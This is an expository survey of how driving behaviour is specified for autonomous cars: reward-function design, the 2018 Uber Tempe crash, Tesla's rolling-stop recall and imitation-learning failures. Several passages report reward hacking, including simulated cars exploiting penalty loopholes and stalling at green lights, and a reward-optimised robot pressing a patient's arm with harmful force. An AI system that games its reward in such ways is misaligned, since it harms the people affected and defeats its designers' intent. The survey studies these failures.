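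The two teams have different requirements for a reward function. Jaeger and colleagues want their reward and the benchmark to have the same best possible policy, and they do. Under both, that policy finishes the route without an infraction. Knox and colleagues also want the reward to rank imperfect policies correctly. Every real policy is imperfect, so their requirement is the one that matters if anybody uses the reward to decide whether a car is fit to drive. A low penalty is much easier to defend if the reward is used only for training and somebody tests the resulting car by a stricter standard.

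### Reward functions since the audit

Low crash penalties are still common in research. In *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025), a simulated car earns 1 point for reaching its goal and loses 0.75 for a collision, after which the trip continues. A car that hits another one and then reaches its goal gets 0.25 points, more than it would get for not moving.

In *Reward-Conditioned Attention*, Benabdelouahad, Hacini and colleagues (2026) studied cars that lost 1 point for a collision. Two of their three reward functions also gave the car 0.2 points for every tenth of a second it made progress, so half a second of progress offset the penalty for a crash.

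Some designers now set different penalties depending on who or what the car hits. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) gives 25 points for arriving, and deducts 10 for hitting a vehicle and 15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist. The order is sensible, but the penalties are not large. If these were the only rewards, the indifference point for hitting pedestrians, the arrival rate at which driving and staying parked score the same, would be 15/40 = 0.375. A car could therefore hit somebody on 62% of its trips, arrive on the rest, and still score higher than a parked car. The full formula also has terms for speed, progress and smoothness, which would shift that figure.

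*Beyond Policy Support* (2026) scores driving in segments of 3.2 seconds. If the car collides or goes more than half a metre off the road, the whole segment scores −5, so progress earlier in that segment can't offset the penalty. The size of the penalty still matters, because if full progress counts as one point per step, a car driving perfectly earns 5 points in about half a second.

Designers still have to choose these numbers, and their choices vary widely. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) compares a simple reward, with a collision coefficient of 0.5, to a more complex one, with a collision coefficient of 3.

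Methods for checking the choice have been slower to appear. In 2024, Abouelazm and colleagues found no framework for validating driving rewards apart from the audit's own checks, which they considered hard to apply by hand in a domain as complex as driving. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) extends the comparison of trips by measuring how closely a reward function's rankings agree with a person's, though the measure is only as good as the preferences the person gives. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, which covers around 100 papers that used CARLA, still lists safety guarantees as an open problem.

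Abouelazm and colleagues would rather change the form of the reward. Most of the papers they reviewed add up separate scores for safety, progress, comfort and traffic rules, so a high score on one can make up for a low score on another. They suggest rulebooks, which rank rules by priority instead of weighting them. If avoiding collisions ranks above making progress, no amount of progress can compensate for a collision. Someone still has to choose the order and define each rule precisely enough for a computer to tell when a car has broken it.

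### Hints and missing outcomes

The audit's remaining checks concern the contents of the formula. Knox and colleagues were confident that 13 of the 19 papers used reward shaping to hint at good driving, and considered two more arguable. Some papers rewarded overtaking or penalised any distance from the centre of the lane. One penalised having the turn signal on. Another penalised changing lanes, which would discourage a car from moving away from a pedestrian behaving unpredictably.

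Of the 10 papers the team examined closely, eight used shaping. None of the eight explicitly separated the hints from the true objective or discussed a guarantee that the hints would leave the best policy unchanged, although Ng, Harada and Russell had published one in 1999.

A hint in the reward can also create a loophole. Jaeger and colleagues retrained Roach, a popular CARLA planner whose reward includes points for matching a target speed set by hand-written rules. At a red light the target speed is zero, so a car earns points while it waits. Some of the trained cars learned to stay put when the light turned green and wait for the next red. Many eventually stopped doing this, but the final policy still approached green lights unusually slowly.

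The audit checked each reward function against a list of outcomes that matter in driving: progress, time, collisions, the law, fuel, wear on the vehicle, the passengers' experience and effects on everybody else. It judged that all 10 reward functions lacked at least one of these, though it calls that judgement highly subjective. A system has no incentive to improve an outcome that its reward function leaves out. For example, a car that earns points for progress and loses none for harsh braking has no incentive to keep its passengers comfortable.

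Designers sometimes omit an outcome from the reward because they do not know how to specify it. Sisask et al. used a map that did not distinguish stop signs from yield signs, and they gave no penalty for crossing either kind of line. They watched 117 stop-sign violations from their tests in CARLA. In 62%, there was nobody the car needed to yield to, and in 14%, the car failed to stop and created a dangerous situation. A reward for yielding properly might help, but they have not yet found a general way for a program to tell whether a car has yielded.

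Even progress is hard to define. Knox and colleagues imagine one taxi service that always drops its passengers halfway and another that cancels half of its trips and completes the rest. Both make the same progress on average, but they would much rather commute with the second. They suggest expressing every outcome in money, which would at least give them a common unit. The US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020. If a kilometre of travel were worth one dollar and a death were penalized by that amount, the break-even rate would be one death per 11.6 million km.

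### Tuning by trial and error

Eight author teams told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their reward functions, and all eight had used trial and error. They wrote a weighted sum, trained a car, watched what it did, and changed the weights or the terms until they were satisfied.

A researcher who deducts 10 points for a crash probably chose that number because it made the car drive acceptably in the simulator, not because they decided a crash was worth 10 points. Part of what the researcher wanted never entered the formula, because it was applied by whoever judged the results and decided when to stop adjusting the reward. Trial and error may also explain why the audit found no spectacular loopholes like the circling boat, since a designer would notice one and change the reward.

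A reward fitted to one learning algorithm and one length of training may work badly with another. Knox and colleagues knew of no research on the consequences when they wrote the audit. Jaeger and colleagues have since provided an example by changing the number of samples that the algorithm processes in each learning step. With 256 samples, Roach's reward produced a driving score of 34. With 1,024, the score fell to 2 because on many routes the car got stuck standing still, which earned it a good reward for position and heading. The same change raised the score for Jaeger and colleagues' own simpler reward from 21 to 38.

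Checking the results may not be enough to tell rewards apart either. Benabdelouahad and colleagues compared three cars that had the same network and training data but different rewards. All three reached an accuracy of about 97% on recorded traffic scenes, so a designer who looked only at accuracy would have had little reason to prefer one reward to another. But the car that earned points mainly for progress gave 33.5% of its network's attention to the planned route, while the one that also lost points for near-collisions gave the route 16.4% and gave somewhat more attention to other road users. Attention here is the weight the network gives to each part of its input, and it does not fully explain what the car does.

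Language models can now design reward functions by trial and error. They write a reward function as code, train a simulated robot with it, read the results and revise the code. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares six such methods and tests 30 design choices, most of which made no clear difference. The resulting rewards often beat those written by people, but a high benchmark score did not reliably mean that the robot did the task as intended. One robot meant to scratch a patient's itch scored well even though it at one point pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons of force, enough to cause severe pain.

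### Whether to blame the learner

Knox and colleagues dislike the terms "reward hacking" and "specification gaming" because they "implicitly and unfairly blame the agent" for correctly optimising a flawed reward function. Krakovna and colleagues use the term "specification gaming" but do not blame the agent either, so the disagreement is mostly about terminology.

A car may also crash because it has learned badly from a good reward, so the designer is not always to blame. The audit's test for telling the two apart compares the return for the bad behaviour with the return for the same trip, changed as little as possible to remove that behaviour. If the bad version earns more, the fault is in the reward; if it earns less, the learner has failed to find something better. Readers of the audited papers often could not make this comparison, because only three of the eight closely examined papers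 that used shaping reported the returns of their trained cars.

Another way to check whether a reward function is at fault is to test it without a learner. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, nine simulated humanoid robots earned at least 75% of the benchmark's reward for walking or crawling, but two of the researchers rated the movements of all nine as unnatural. To rule out the learning algorithm as the cause, the researchers wrote two simple programs by hand. One made the robot hop while facing backwards, and the other made it rock in place. Both earned about as much as the trained robots without any learning, so the fault had to be in the reward.

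Sisask et al. inspected 110 red-light violations by one of their trained cars and found two causes. In about 16%, the car had swung into the oncoming lane to get around the stop line, because the penalty applied only to crossing the line and the line covered only the car's own side of the road. They call this reward hacking and propose an additional penalty for driving through the intersection on red. In the other 84%, the light had changed after the car crossed the line. The training rule did not penalize this, but the CARLA benchmark counts it as a violation if the car is not yet fully inside the intersection.

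## The Uber test car in Tempe, 2018: a pedestrian the design did not provide for

At 9:58 pm on 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo XC90 to which Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had added its own sensors and software. An automated driving system was controlling the car, and an operator sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency.

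The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents and recommends changes but does not regulate, obtained the car's data from Uber. Its *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) sets out what the software concluded at each moment and which rules it then applied. The rules that mattered covered how to predict where other road users would go and when to brake, and rewards play no part in the report's account.

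### The last six seconds

The road was dry and lit by street lamps, and the speed limit was 45 mph. Herzberg was crossing from the median, on the car's left, towards the right side of the road. There was no crosswalk, and the median had signs against crossing there. The car's radar first detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, from about 350 feet (107 metres) away. The system tracked her until the crash but kept changing its estimate of what she was.

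| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other (unknown object) | Not moving |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Not moving |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between not moving and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Not moving |
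| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Not moving, partly in the car's way |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its way |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its way |

Until 1.5 seconds before impact, the software did not predict that she would be in the car's path at all. It then planned to steer around her on the right, the direction she was walking. By 1.2 seconds before impact, that plan no longer worked, and the system detected an emergency. An alarm sounded 0.2 seconds before impact. The operator took hold of the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph, and braked 0.7 seconds after impact.

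The car had slowed a little by then, but not for her. It was preparing for a right turn at the next intersection.

### Why the predicted path was wrong

Uber's software predicted an object's path from its tracking history (the places where the system had already detected it) and from a goal typical of that kind of object. For a vehicle in a traffic lane, the goal was usually to drive along the lane. The software assigned no goal to an object classified as "other". It treated such an object as stationary and did not classify it as a possible obstacle unless it was directly in the car's path.

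The software changed its classification of Herzberg repeatedly, and each time it stopped using her earlier tracking history to predict her path. For that prediction, a pedestrian it had tracked walking sideways for two seconds counted as a new object that had never moved.

The lost history probably doesn't explain the whole error. The classification stayed at "bicycle" from 2.5 to 1.5 seconds before impact, so the software had one second of uninterrupted tracking. It still predicted that she would travel along the left lane, as a cyclist normally would.

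The design also had no provision for people crossing away from a crosswalk. The software could assign the goal of crossing to a pedestrian near a crosswalk, but it gave pedestrians elsewhere no goal. How much this contributed to the crash is less clear than many accounts suggest. The NTSB's final report and its more technical *Vehicle Automation Report* state that the system never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian because she was crossing where there was no crosswalk. But they also explain that the software could use measured speed to predict a crossing path anywhere for someone it steadily classified as a pedestrian. If so, the missing goal would have mattered less than the failure to recognise her as a pedestrian.

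### One second without braking

Uber's software defined an emergency as a situation in which preventing a collision would take a deceleration of more than 7 m/s² or a jerk (the rate at which deceleration builds up) of more than 5 m/s³. When the software detected an emergency, it held back any planned braking for one second, a procedure called "action suppression". During that second the system checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path. The operator also had a chance to take over, but got no alert when the second began.

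If the danger remained after one second, the software braked up to its limits only when doing so would prevent the collision entirely. Otherwise it sounded an alarm and began to slow the car gradually, even if braking hard would have made the crash less severe.

Together, these rules made hard braking unlikely. Action suppression began only when braking within the limits could no longer prevent a collision, and waiting a second would usually make the problem worse. The car could therefore brake hard only if the situation had eased during that second, for example because the other road user had moved away or the system had revised its estimate.

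In Tempe the car slowed from 43.2 mph to 40.5 mph during that second. At the average of those speeds, 41.85 mph, it covered about 18.7 metres (61 feet). Based on the recorded speeds, it was about 22 metres from Herzberg at the start of the second and less than 4 metres from her at the end.

The car could not have stopped in time within Uber's limits even if it had started braking at once. At a deceleration of 7 m/s², a car travelling at 19.3 metres per second (43.2 mph) needs

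19.3² / (2 × 7) ≈ 26.6 metres

to stop. The jerk limit made matters worse, because at 5 m/s³ the brakes would have needed 1.4 seconds to reach full deceleration. By the same kind of rough calculation, immediate braking within both limits would have lowered the impact speed from 39 mph to between 30 and 35 mph. With the jerk limit of 20 m/s³ that Uber adopted after the crash, the impact speed would have been a little over 20 mph. So the suppressed second was costly, but removing it would have achieved much less if Uber had left the jerk limit alone.

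Uber told investigators that it had introduced action suppression because of false alarms, in which the system detected a hazard that did not exist and might make an unnecessary extreme manoeuvre. The concern was reasonable, since a car that brakes hard for no reason can cause a crash behind it. Uber's test cars had been in 37 earlier crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of them another vehicle had hit the test car from behind, though the investigators did not link those collisions to false alarms. The NTSB accepted that a short suppression might be technically reasonable in a system under development. It criticised Uber for combining the suppression with a design that did not brake just to soften an impact, which left fewer safeguards if the operator failed to act.

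### The operator who was supposed to intervene

Uber had instructed the operator to watch the road and the system, keep her hands hovering over the steering wheel and her foot over the brake, and take control in an emergency. Company policy prohibited using a phone while driving.

The operator's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. The inward-facing camera showed her looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put the phone, for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. She looked down about 6 seconds before the crash and looked up about 1 second before it. She told investigators that she had been using the tablet that operators used to communicate with the system, but the tablet's data showed no interaction at that time.

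She also told police that Herzberg "came out of nowhere", according to ABC15's *Backup driver in self driving Uber that killed woman pleads guilty*. The car's video, in which Herzberg appears only about 2 seconds before impact, seems to support this but makes the road look much darker than it was. When police repeated the approach under the same lighting, the officer at the wheel could see a colleague with a bicycle from 637 feet away.

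The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice Herzberg and start responding. The car came out of a curve 3.9 seconds before impact, and full braking within the next 1.9 seconds would have stopped it short of her.

Her inattention was an example of automation complacency, the tendency of people to monitor a system less carefully when it rarely fails. She had completed the same route 73 times with the system driving. Uber's safety plan depended on a human monitoring the system, but research consistently finds that people are very poor at this and get worse at it as the automation improves.

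Uber had also made her job harder. Until the autumn of 2017, it put two people in each car, one to watch the road and one to record unusual events. It then gave both tasks to a single operator, which allowed it to run more cars. Uber had cameras that could have caught operators using their phones, but supervisors rarely reviewed the recordings. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it identified 18 operators who had broken the phone policy and dismissed nine of them. Investigators found no evidence that anybody had checked this operator's recordings before the crash.

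### The Volvo's own emergency braking

The XC90 came from the factory with a system that could warn the driver of a collision and brake automatically for pedestrians and cyclists. It switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Uber and Volvo considered the two incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies, and because the brakes could not prioritize one system's command over the other's.

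After the crash, Volvo simulated its system's response to 20 variations in Herzberg's walking speed and direction. The system would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and started braking 1.4 seconds before. Without any action by the driver, the car avoided the collision in 17 of the 20 variations and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. In the 17, slowing the car gave her time to walk out of its way. Braking can therefore prevent a collision even when the car can't stop before reaching the pedestrian's path.

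Volvo ran this simulation on its own product and assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. But the British research centre Thatcham Research recreated the crash on a closed course with a standard XC90 and a moving dummy, and that car also avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

### The probable cause and the legal outcome

The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the automated driving system, because her personal phone had visually distracted her throughout the trip. It listed three contributing failures by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group: inadequate procedures for assessing safety risks, ineffective oversight of operators, and a lack of adequate measures against automation complacency. It attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture. The other contributing factors were that Herzberg, impaired by drugs,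 crossed outside a crosswalk, and that the Arizona Department of Transportation did not sufficiently oversee automated vehicle testing.

That statement omits the software's errors, although the NTSB's findings cover them at length. The investigators expected a system under development to make mistakes, so they focused on whether Uber had adequate safeguards against them. At the time of the crash, Uber's self-driving group had no safety division, formal safety plan or dedicated safety manager.

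The NTSB does not assign legal blame; that fell to prosecutors and the civil courts. In 2019 prosecutors said Uber was not criminally liable, and the company settled a civil case with Herzberg's family (Ryan et al., 2024, *What's my role?*). Prosecutors originally charged the operator with negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation (WSIU, 2023, *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment*).

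### What Uber changed

Uber stopped all testing on public roads the day after the crash and resumed that December, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh with a top speed of 25 mph. Uber had changed each of the rules described above. The software could now assign the goal of crossing the road to a pedestrian at any location, and it kept an object's tracking history when the classification changed. Uber had removed action suppression, and the car now braked hard even if that could only make a crash less severe. Uber also moved its radars to another frequency and worked with Volvo on which system should have priority, after which Volvo's emergency braking stayed on.

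Uber also put a second person back in each car, installed a camera that alerted the operator and a supervisor when the operator looked away for several seconds, and set up a separate safety department.

Uber then replayed the sensor data from the crash through a September 2018 version of the software. It reported that the new version recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the actual impact, predicted that she would cross, and started braking more than 4 seconds before the impact. The result is encouraging, but it is limited because Uber ran the test itself on a case its engineers already knew. The new version also contained other changes, so the test can't show which of them led to the improvement.

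### Whether the car did what it was told

The automated driving system recorded no sensor or system failures during the trip, and the NTSB found no mechanical defect that could have affected the car's performance. The prediction and braking software followed its programmed rules throughout, including the rule against braking hard when it could not prevent a crash.

The misclassification is harder to describe as obedience, because nobody had told the system to classify a woman pushing a bicycle as a vehicle. It was what Turing called an error of conclusion, in which a working machine reaches a false result. The later rules then handled that result as their authors had specified.

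Someone who believes that harm must come from a bad order could say that Uber gave one by not providing for pedestrians away from crosswalks, which is a fair criticism. But if an "order" includes everything the designers failed to mention, no accident could count against the claim that AI systems do only what they are told, and the claim would not help prevent one. The training slides *Applying Systems Thinking to System Safety Requirements* attribute most software-related accidents to flawed requirements, such as conditions that nobody provided for, and warn that making the software more "correct" will not make it safer in such cases.

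Uber could not claim that people crossing between intersections were too unlikely to plan for. Cruise staff made that kind of claim after a 2023 collision, when they called tracking a struck pedestrian an "insane hypothetical" (quoted in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024)). Uber's cars, however, had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times, and its operators told investigators that they routinely met people crossing between intersections. Uber even trained operators for these encounters on a closed course, using motorised dummies. But it did not give the software a matching rule, so when the operator looked away, the car had no other provision for a pedestrian like Herzberg.

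## Tesla's driving software: a programmed rolling stop, then habits learned from human drivers

Uber gave its software no rule for people who cross between intersections. Tesla, by contrast, programmed some of its cars to roll through stop signs, which US traffic law forbids, and the cars did as programmed.

The rule was part of an early version of Full Self-Driving (FSD), an option on Tesla's cars. Despite the name, the version Tesla sells to car owners is driver assistance for ordinary streets, so a human driver must supervise it.

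On 20 October 2020, Tesla sent an update to the small group of customers who were testing the software, then called FSD Beta. The update let a car pass through an all-way stop, an intersection where every driver faces a stop sign, at up to 5.6 mph. According to Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), the car did this only if seven conditions held:

1. The function was on in the car's FSD Beta profile settings.
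2. The car was approaching an all-way stop.
3. It was travelling below 5.6 mph.
4. It detected no relevant moving cars near the intersection.
5. It detected no relevant pedestrians or cyclists near the intersection.
6. It had sufficient visibility as it approached.
7. Every road into the intersection had a speed limit of 30 mph or less.

If any condition failed, the car came to a complete stop. The maximum speed for a rolling stop was 2.5 metres per second, about the pace of a slow jog.

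Tesla discussed the function with the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicles and oversees recalls, on 10 and 19 January 2022. On 20 January it decided on a software recall, a formal notice to the regulator that software has a safety defect. Such defects are usually fixed with an update, and this one disabled the function. Tesla told owners in *Update Vehicle Firmware to Disable FSD Beta “Rolling Stop” Functionality* that it had issued the recall "proactively", but it decided on the recall the day after its second discussion with NHTSA.

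The recall covered 53,822 vehicles. Tesla estimated that 100% of them had the defect, as expected for a function that worked as designed. The company knew of no crashes, injuries or warranty claims connected with the rolling stops.

This case fits the idea that harm comes from a bad order better than any other road case in this survey. Programmers wrote an explicit rule, the car complied, and the regulator objected to the rule. The fourth and fifth conditions depended on what the car detected, so if the software missed a cyclist, it would treat the intersection as empty and roll through. A complete stop would have given the software and the driver a little longer to notice the mistake. That is a reason to call the order bad, though some people would dispute this because careful human drivers bend traffic rules too.

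Disabling the function did not make every car stop properly. In February 2023, Tesla recalled all 362,758 vehicles with FSD Beta (Krisher, 2023, *Tesla recalls all 362,758 vehicles with Full Self-Driving Beta*). NHTSA had found in its own tests that, in certain rare circumstances, the cars might not stop completely at a stop sign, might drive straight on from a turn-only lane, or might enter an intersection on a yellow light without proper caution. They could also respond badly to changes in the speed limit. Tesla carried out the recall "while not concurring with the agency's analysis". It knew of 18 warranty claims that the software might have caused, but of no injuries or deaths. This time NHTSA described the cars' behaviour without pointing to a rule in the software that required any of it.

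### From written code to recorded driving

By then, Tesla was developing a planner that would learn from human drivers. The project had analysed 10 million frames of video from customers' cars by early 2023, according to *Cars that learn from humans*, an extract from Walter Isaacson's biography of Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk. Isaacson also reported, as Teslarati noted, that the network began to perform well only after training on more than a million video clips.

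Musk showed the result, version 12 of FSD, in a live-streamed drive around Palo Alto in August 2023. Version 12 dropped more than 300,000 lines of hand-written C++ code that version 11 had used, according to InsideEVs' *Key Takeaways From Tesla CEO Elon Musk’s FSD V12 Test Drive*. Musk told viewers that "there is no line of code that says stop at a stop sign", according to the transcript in Tesmanian's *Elon Musk Shows Tesla FSD Beta V12 Live Test Drive on X*. He said nobody had programmed the car to give cyclists room or taught it the concept of a roundabout, and that Tesla had shown it videos of roundabouts instead.

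Version 12 reached customers in early 2024. Software other than the learned planner could also control the car. InsideEVs' *Tesla Full Self-Driving Version 12.3* describes an incident in which automatic emergency braking took over, although the driving software seemed to have the situation under control.

Tesla had therefore begun telling its cars what to do through examples instead of programmed rules. This created a problem at stop signs. During the August 2023 drive, Musk said that only about 0.5% of human drivers come to a full stop at them, InsideEVs reported. If that figure is roughly right, a network that copied ordinary drivers would bring back the rolling stop that Tesla had recalled. Musk said Tesla had trained the system to stop completely because regulators insisted on it.

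Tesla used only some of the recordings. In *Cars that learn from humans*, the Tesla engineer Dhaval Shroff was asked whether the car would be only as good as an average driver. He answered, "No, because we only use data from humans when they handled a situation well". People in Buffalo, New York, and elsewhere watched the videos and graded the driving. Their grades partly replaced a programmer's rules, because they determined which behaviour the network would copy. But a grader who approves a clip of a skilful turn also approves the rest of the driving in it, possibly including rolling past a stop sign.

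In *Article 39*, a page about its request for an exemption from European rules on driver assistance, Tesla says that a neural network at the core of FSD learns to imitate safe, high-quality human driving. It lists obedience to traffic rules and signals among the "natural emergent properties" of this learning, which implies that its cars mostly obey the law because the drivers in the recordings did. Tesla considers the system incompatible with regulations that assume fixed rules.

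### How small errors grow

A network trained to imitate human drivers can predict their actions very accurately on recordings it has not seen and still drive badly, because on the road its own actions determine which situation comes next.

Good drivers seldom drift 40 centimetres towards the kerb, so the recordings contain few examples of how to get back. If the car drifts that far, the network's next prediction is less reliable and may take the car even farther from anything in the recordings.

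The effect on a whole trip can be large. Let ε be the chance of a mistake at each step while the car is in familiar situations, and suppose the worst, that after one mistake it never gets back to them. The chance that it has gone wrong by step t is 1 − (1 − ε)ᵗ. Over a trip of T steps, the expected number of steps on which it is driving badly is the sum of those chances, which for small εT is approximately

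εT² / 2

In an invented example, a car that makes ten decisions per second for 100 seconds takes 1,000 steps. If ε is 0.0001, the exact sum is about 48 bad steps for a car that never recovers from a mistake, compared with εT = 0.1 for one that always recovers immediately. Doubling the trip's length raises the first figure to about 187, nearly four times as many. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) proved that the number of bad steps from imitation can grow with the square of the trip's length. Real cars usually recover from small errors, so the formula describes a worst case.

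Ross, Gordon and Bagnell proposed a remedy in 2011. They let the learner drive, asked an expert for the right action in each situation the learner reached, and added the answers to the training data. That works well in a simulator, but on a public road it means letting an unfinished system make mistakes in traffic.

Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018) supplied the missing examples another way in *ChauffeurNet*, a study at the self-driving company Waymo. They trained their network on nearly 30 million examples, about 60 days of continuous driving, and gave it a simplified overhead picture of the scene so that it did not also have to learn to see. It still could not handle complex situations by imitation alone. They then altered some of the recordings, shifting the car away from the path the human had taken and adding a smooth path back to it. In some of the altered examples, the car collided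 with something or left the road.

Copying those examples would have taught the network to crash, so Bansal and colleagues also penalized collisions and leaving the road during training. In simulation, the network with these changes got around parked cars and recovered from disturbances much better than the version that only imitated. It also drove a real car. The penalties expressed part of what the engineers wanted that examples alone had not conveyed.

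### Copying the wrong cue

A network may also predict an action correctly for the wrong reason. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates this with a car whose dashboard has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. One network is trained on images of the road and the dashboard, and another on the same images with the dashboard covered. Both predict the driver's braking well on recordings. But the first network may learn to brake when the light is on. When it drives, the light stays off until it brakes, so the light can't prompt it to brake for a pedestrian.

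People often retell the brake light as an experiment, but it was an illustration, and de Haan and colleagues gave no crash figures for it. They did reprint figures from an earlier driving study, in which one network had access to the recent past and another saw only the present:

| | With recent past | Present only |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error on recordings | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Interventions | 2.94 | 1.30 |
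| Collisions | 6.49 | 3.38 |

The network with more information predicted the recorded drivers better, yet it had nearly twice as many collisions. A network can easily come to rely on the recent past, because what a driver did a moment ago strongly predicts what they will do next, even though it gives little information about why they do it.

In experiments, de Haan and colleagues added a similar cue to video games, including the racing game Enduro, by printing the player's previous action as a small number on the screen. Networks that learned from these pictures played worse than networks that learned from the same pictures without the number. To find out which inputs mattered, the researchers trained a network to act on many different subsets of them, then let it play a few games or asked an expert about selected situations. Recordings alone were not enough to identify the real cause, because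 it nearly always appeared together with the misleading cue.

Bansal and colleagues had encountered the same problem. Their network learned to continue the car's past motion instead of reacting to the scene, so they removed the past motion from half of the training examples.

*Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (Codevilla, Santana and colleagues, 2019) reported that cars that learned to drive in the CARLA simulator sometimes stopped and never started again. If a car waits at a red light for 30 seconds and the camera records ten frames per second, about 299 frames show a car that should stay still, and perhaps one shows the moment to go. A network that always predicts "stay still" at zero speed is right on about 99.7% of those frames. But when the network drives, that prediction keeps the car at zero speed, which leads the network to predict "stay still"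 again.

Codevilla and colleagues' cars stayed still because they had picked up a coincidence in the data. They had no score to maximise, and they were copying a programmed expert, so human bad habits played no part. The cars whose reward function penalised only collisions looked the same from outside, but they stood still because that was the best policy for their score. The researchers reduced the problem by also training the network to estimate the car's speed from the camera image, which encouraged it to use signs of motion in the scene instead of relying on the speedometer reading.

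### Whether more data or added rewards cure it

Codevilla and colleagues had 100 hours of simulated driving, but the recordings were so repetitive that performance sometimes levelled off or fell as they added more of them. That result is now a poor guide to what large systems can do.

*Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025) studied Waymo models using 500,000 hours of driving data. The models' predictions improved steadily as the computing power used for training increased. Performance also improved in closed-loop simulation, where the model's own actions determine what happens next. The simulation result is good evidence that scale reduces the failures described above, because accurate predictions on recordings alone would not show that a car can cope with its own mistakes.

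More data steadily improves the network but leaves two problems. Even in larger collections, which contain more near misses and recoveries, the rarest situations remain rare. Extra data also can't correct a habit that most drivers share. If nearly everybody rolls through stop signs, a million more clips of ordinary driving will only strengthen the network's prediction that drivers roll through them.

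Adding reinforcement learning (learning from reward) addresses the problem more directly, because the car practises in situations it has caused. *Imitation Is Not Enough* (2022), a paper by Waymo researchers, reported that adding simple rewards to imitation cut failures by more than 38% in the hardest scenarios. Imitation alone already did well in the easy scenarios, which the recordings covered thoroughly.

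In *RAD*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) turned recorded streets into realistic three-dimensional copies, where a planner that had first learned by imitation practised by trial and error, with penalties for colliding or straying from the expert's path. They kept some imitation in the training so that the car would still drive like a person. On streets not used in training, it collided about a third as often as planners trained only by imitation. However, the other road users repeated their recorded movements whatever the car did, so the test could not show how the planner would cope with people who react to it.

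Rewards also bring back the problems of specifying a score. Zhu and colleagues, for example, found poorer lane keeping in some planners optimised for a benchmark. The research suggests that more data improves imitation, and that practice with rewards improves it further, provided the rewards cover what matters. Neither has yet removed the need to test the finished car on the behaviour in question.

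### Red lights and opposing lanes

Tesla's own cars have since given NHTSA a reason to ask such questions. On 7 October 2025 the agency opened an investigation into traffic violations by cars using FSD. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025) put the number of vehicles at 2,882,566 and listed 58 incidents, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries but no deaths. The reports fell mainly into these groups:

| Alleged behaviour | Drivers' complaints | Crash reports | Media reports |
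|---|---|---|---|
| Going against a red light, or misreading the signal | 18 | 6 | 1 |
| Entering opposing lanes or turning the wrong way into a road | 18 | 2 | 2 |
| Going straight from a turn-only lane, or turning from a through lane | 6 | 4 | 1 |

Some reports belong to more than one group, so adding up the rows would count them more than once. Tesla submitted the crash reports under a standing order that requires manufacturers to report certain crashes involving automated driving or driver assistance.

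In all six red-light crashes, the car entered the intersection against the light and collided with other vehicles. Four of the crashes injured people. At least some of the cars had first stopped completely. Several incidents happened at the same intersection in Joppa, Maryland, which led NHTSA to think the problem might be repeatable. NHTSA understood that Tesla had since taken action there, but did not describe what Tesla had changed.

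By December, the agency's count had grown 38%, from the original 58 incidents to 80 reports, although publicity about an investigation can prompt people to complain. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025) referred to 62 complaints, 14 crash reports and 4 media reports.

Neither number shows how often FSD commits violations, because drivers choose whether to complain and the nearly 2.9 million equipped cars could have driven a very long way without a violation. To calculate a rate, NHTSA would need the distance the cars covered with FSD switched on, which it asked Tesla to provide.

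It also asked Tesla for a timeline of each crash, starting 30 seconds before the first violation, that could show why the crash happened. The timeline had to include how the software classified the traffic lights, signs and lane markings, whether that classification was accurate, whether it conflicted with the map, and what the car planned to do. The software might have mistaken a red light for green, which is a fault in perception, or recognised the red light and gone anyway. In the second case, the fault lies in the choice of action, and engineers would have to look at the training or at any remaining rules.

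NHTSA has not published an answer to that question, and neither the agency nor Tesla has said that the cars learned to run red lights from human drivers. The investigation covers both FSD Beta and its successor, FSD (Supervised), so it includes software from before and after the change to learned driving. The cars in the February 2023 recall had driven straight on from turn-only lanes before version 12 existed. InsideEVs reported that Musk had to stop version 12 from running a red light during his own demonstration, but that incident alone could not show whether the network had misread the signal or copied something from a recording.

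NHTSA acknowledged that drivers using FSD, a driver-assistance system, remain responsible for obeying traffic law. But it is also examining whether the cars made some movements so unexpectedly that drivers had no real chance to supervise them. Several complaints alleged that the car gave no warning of what it was about to do.

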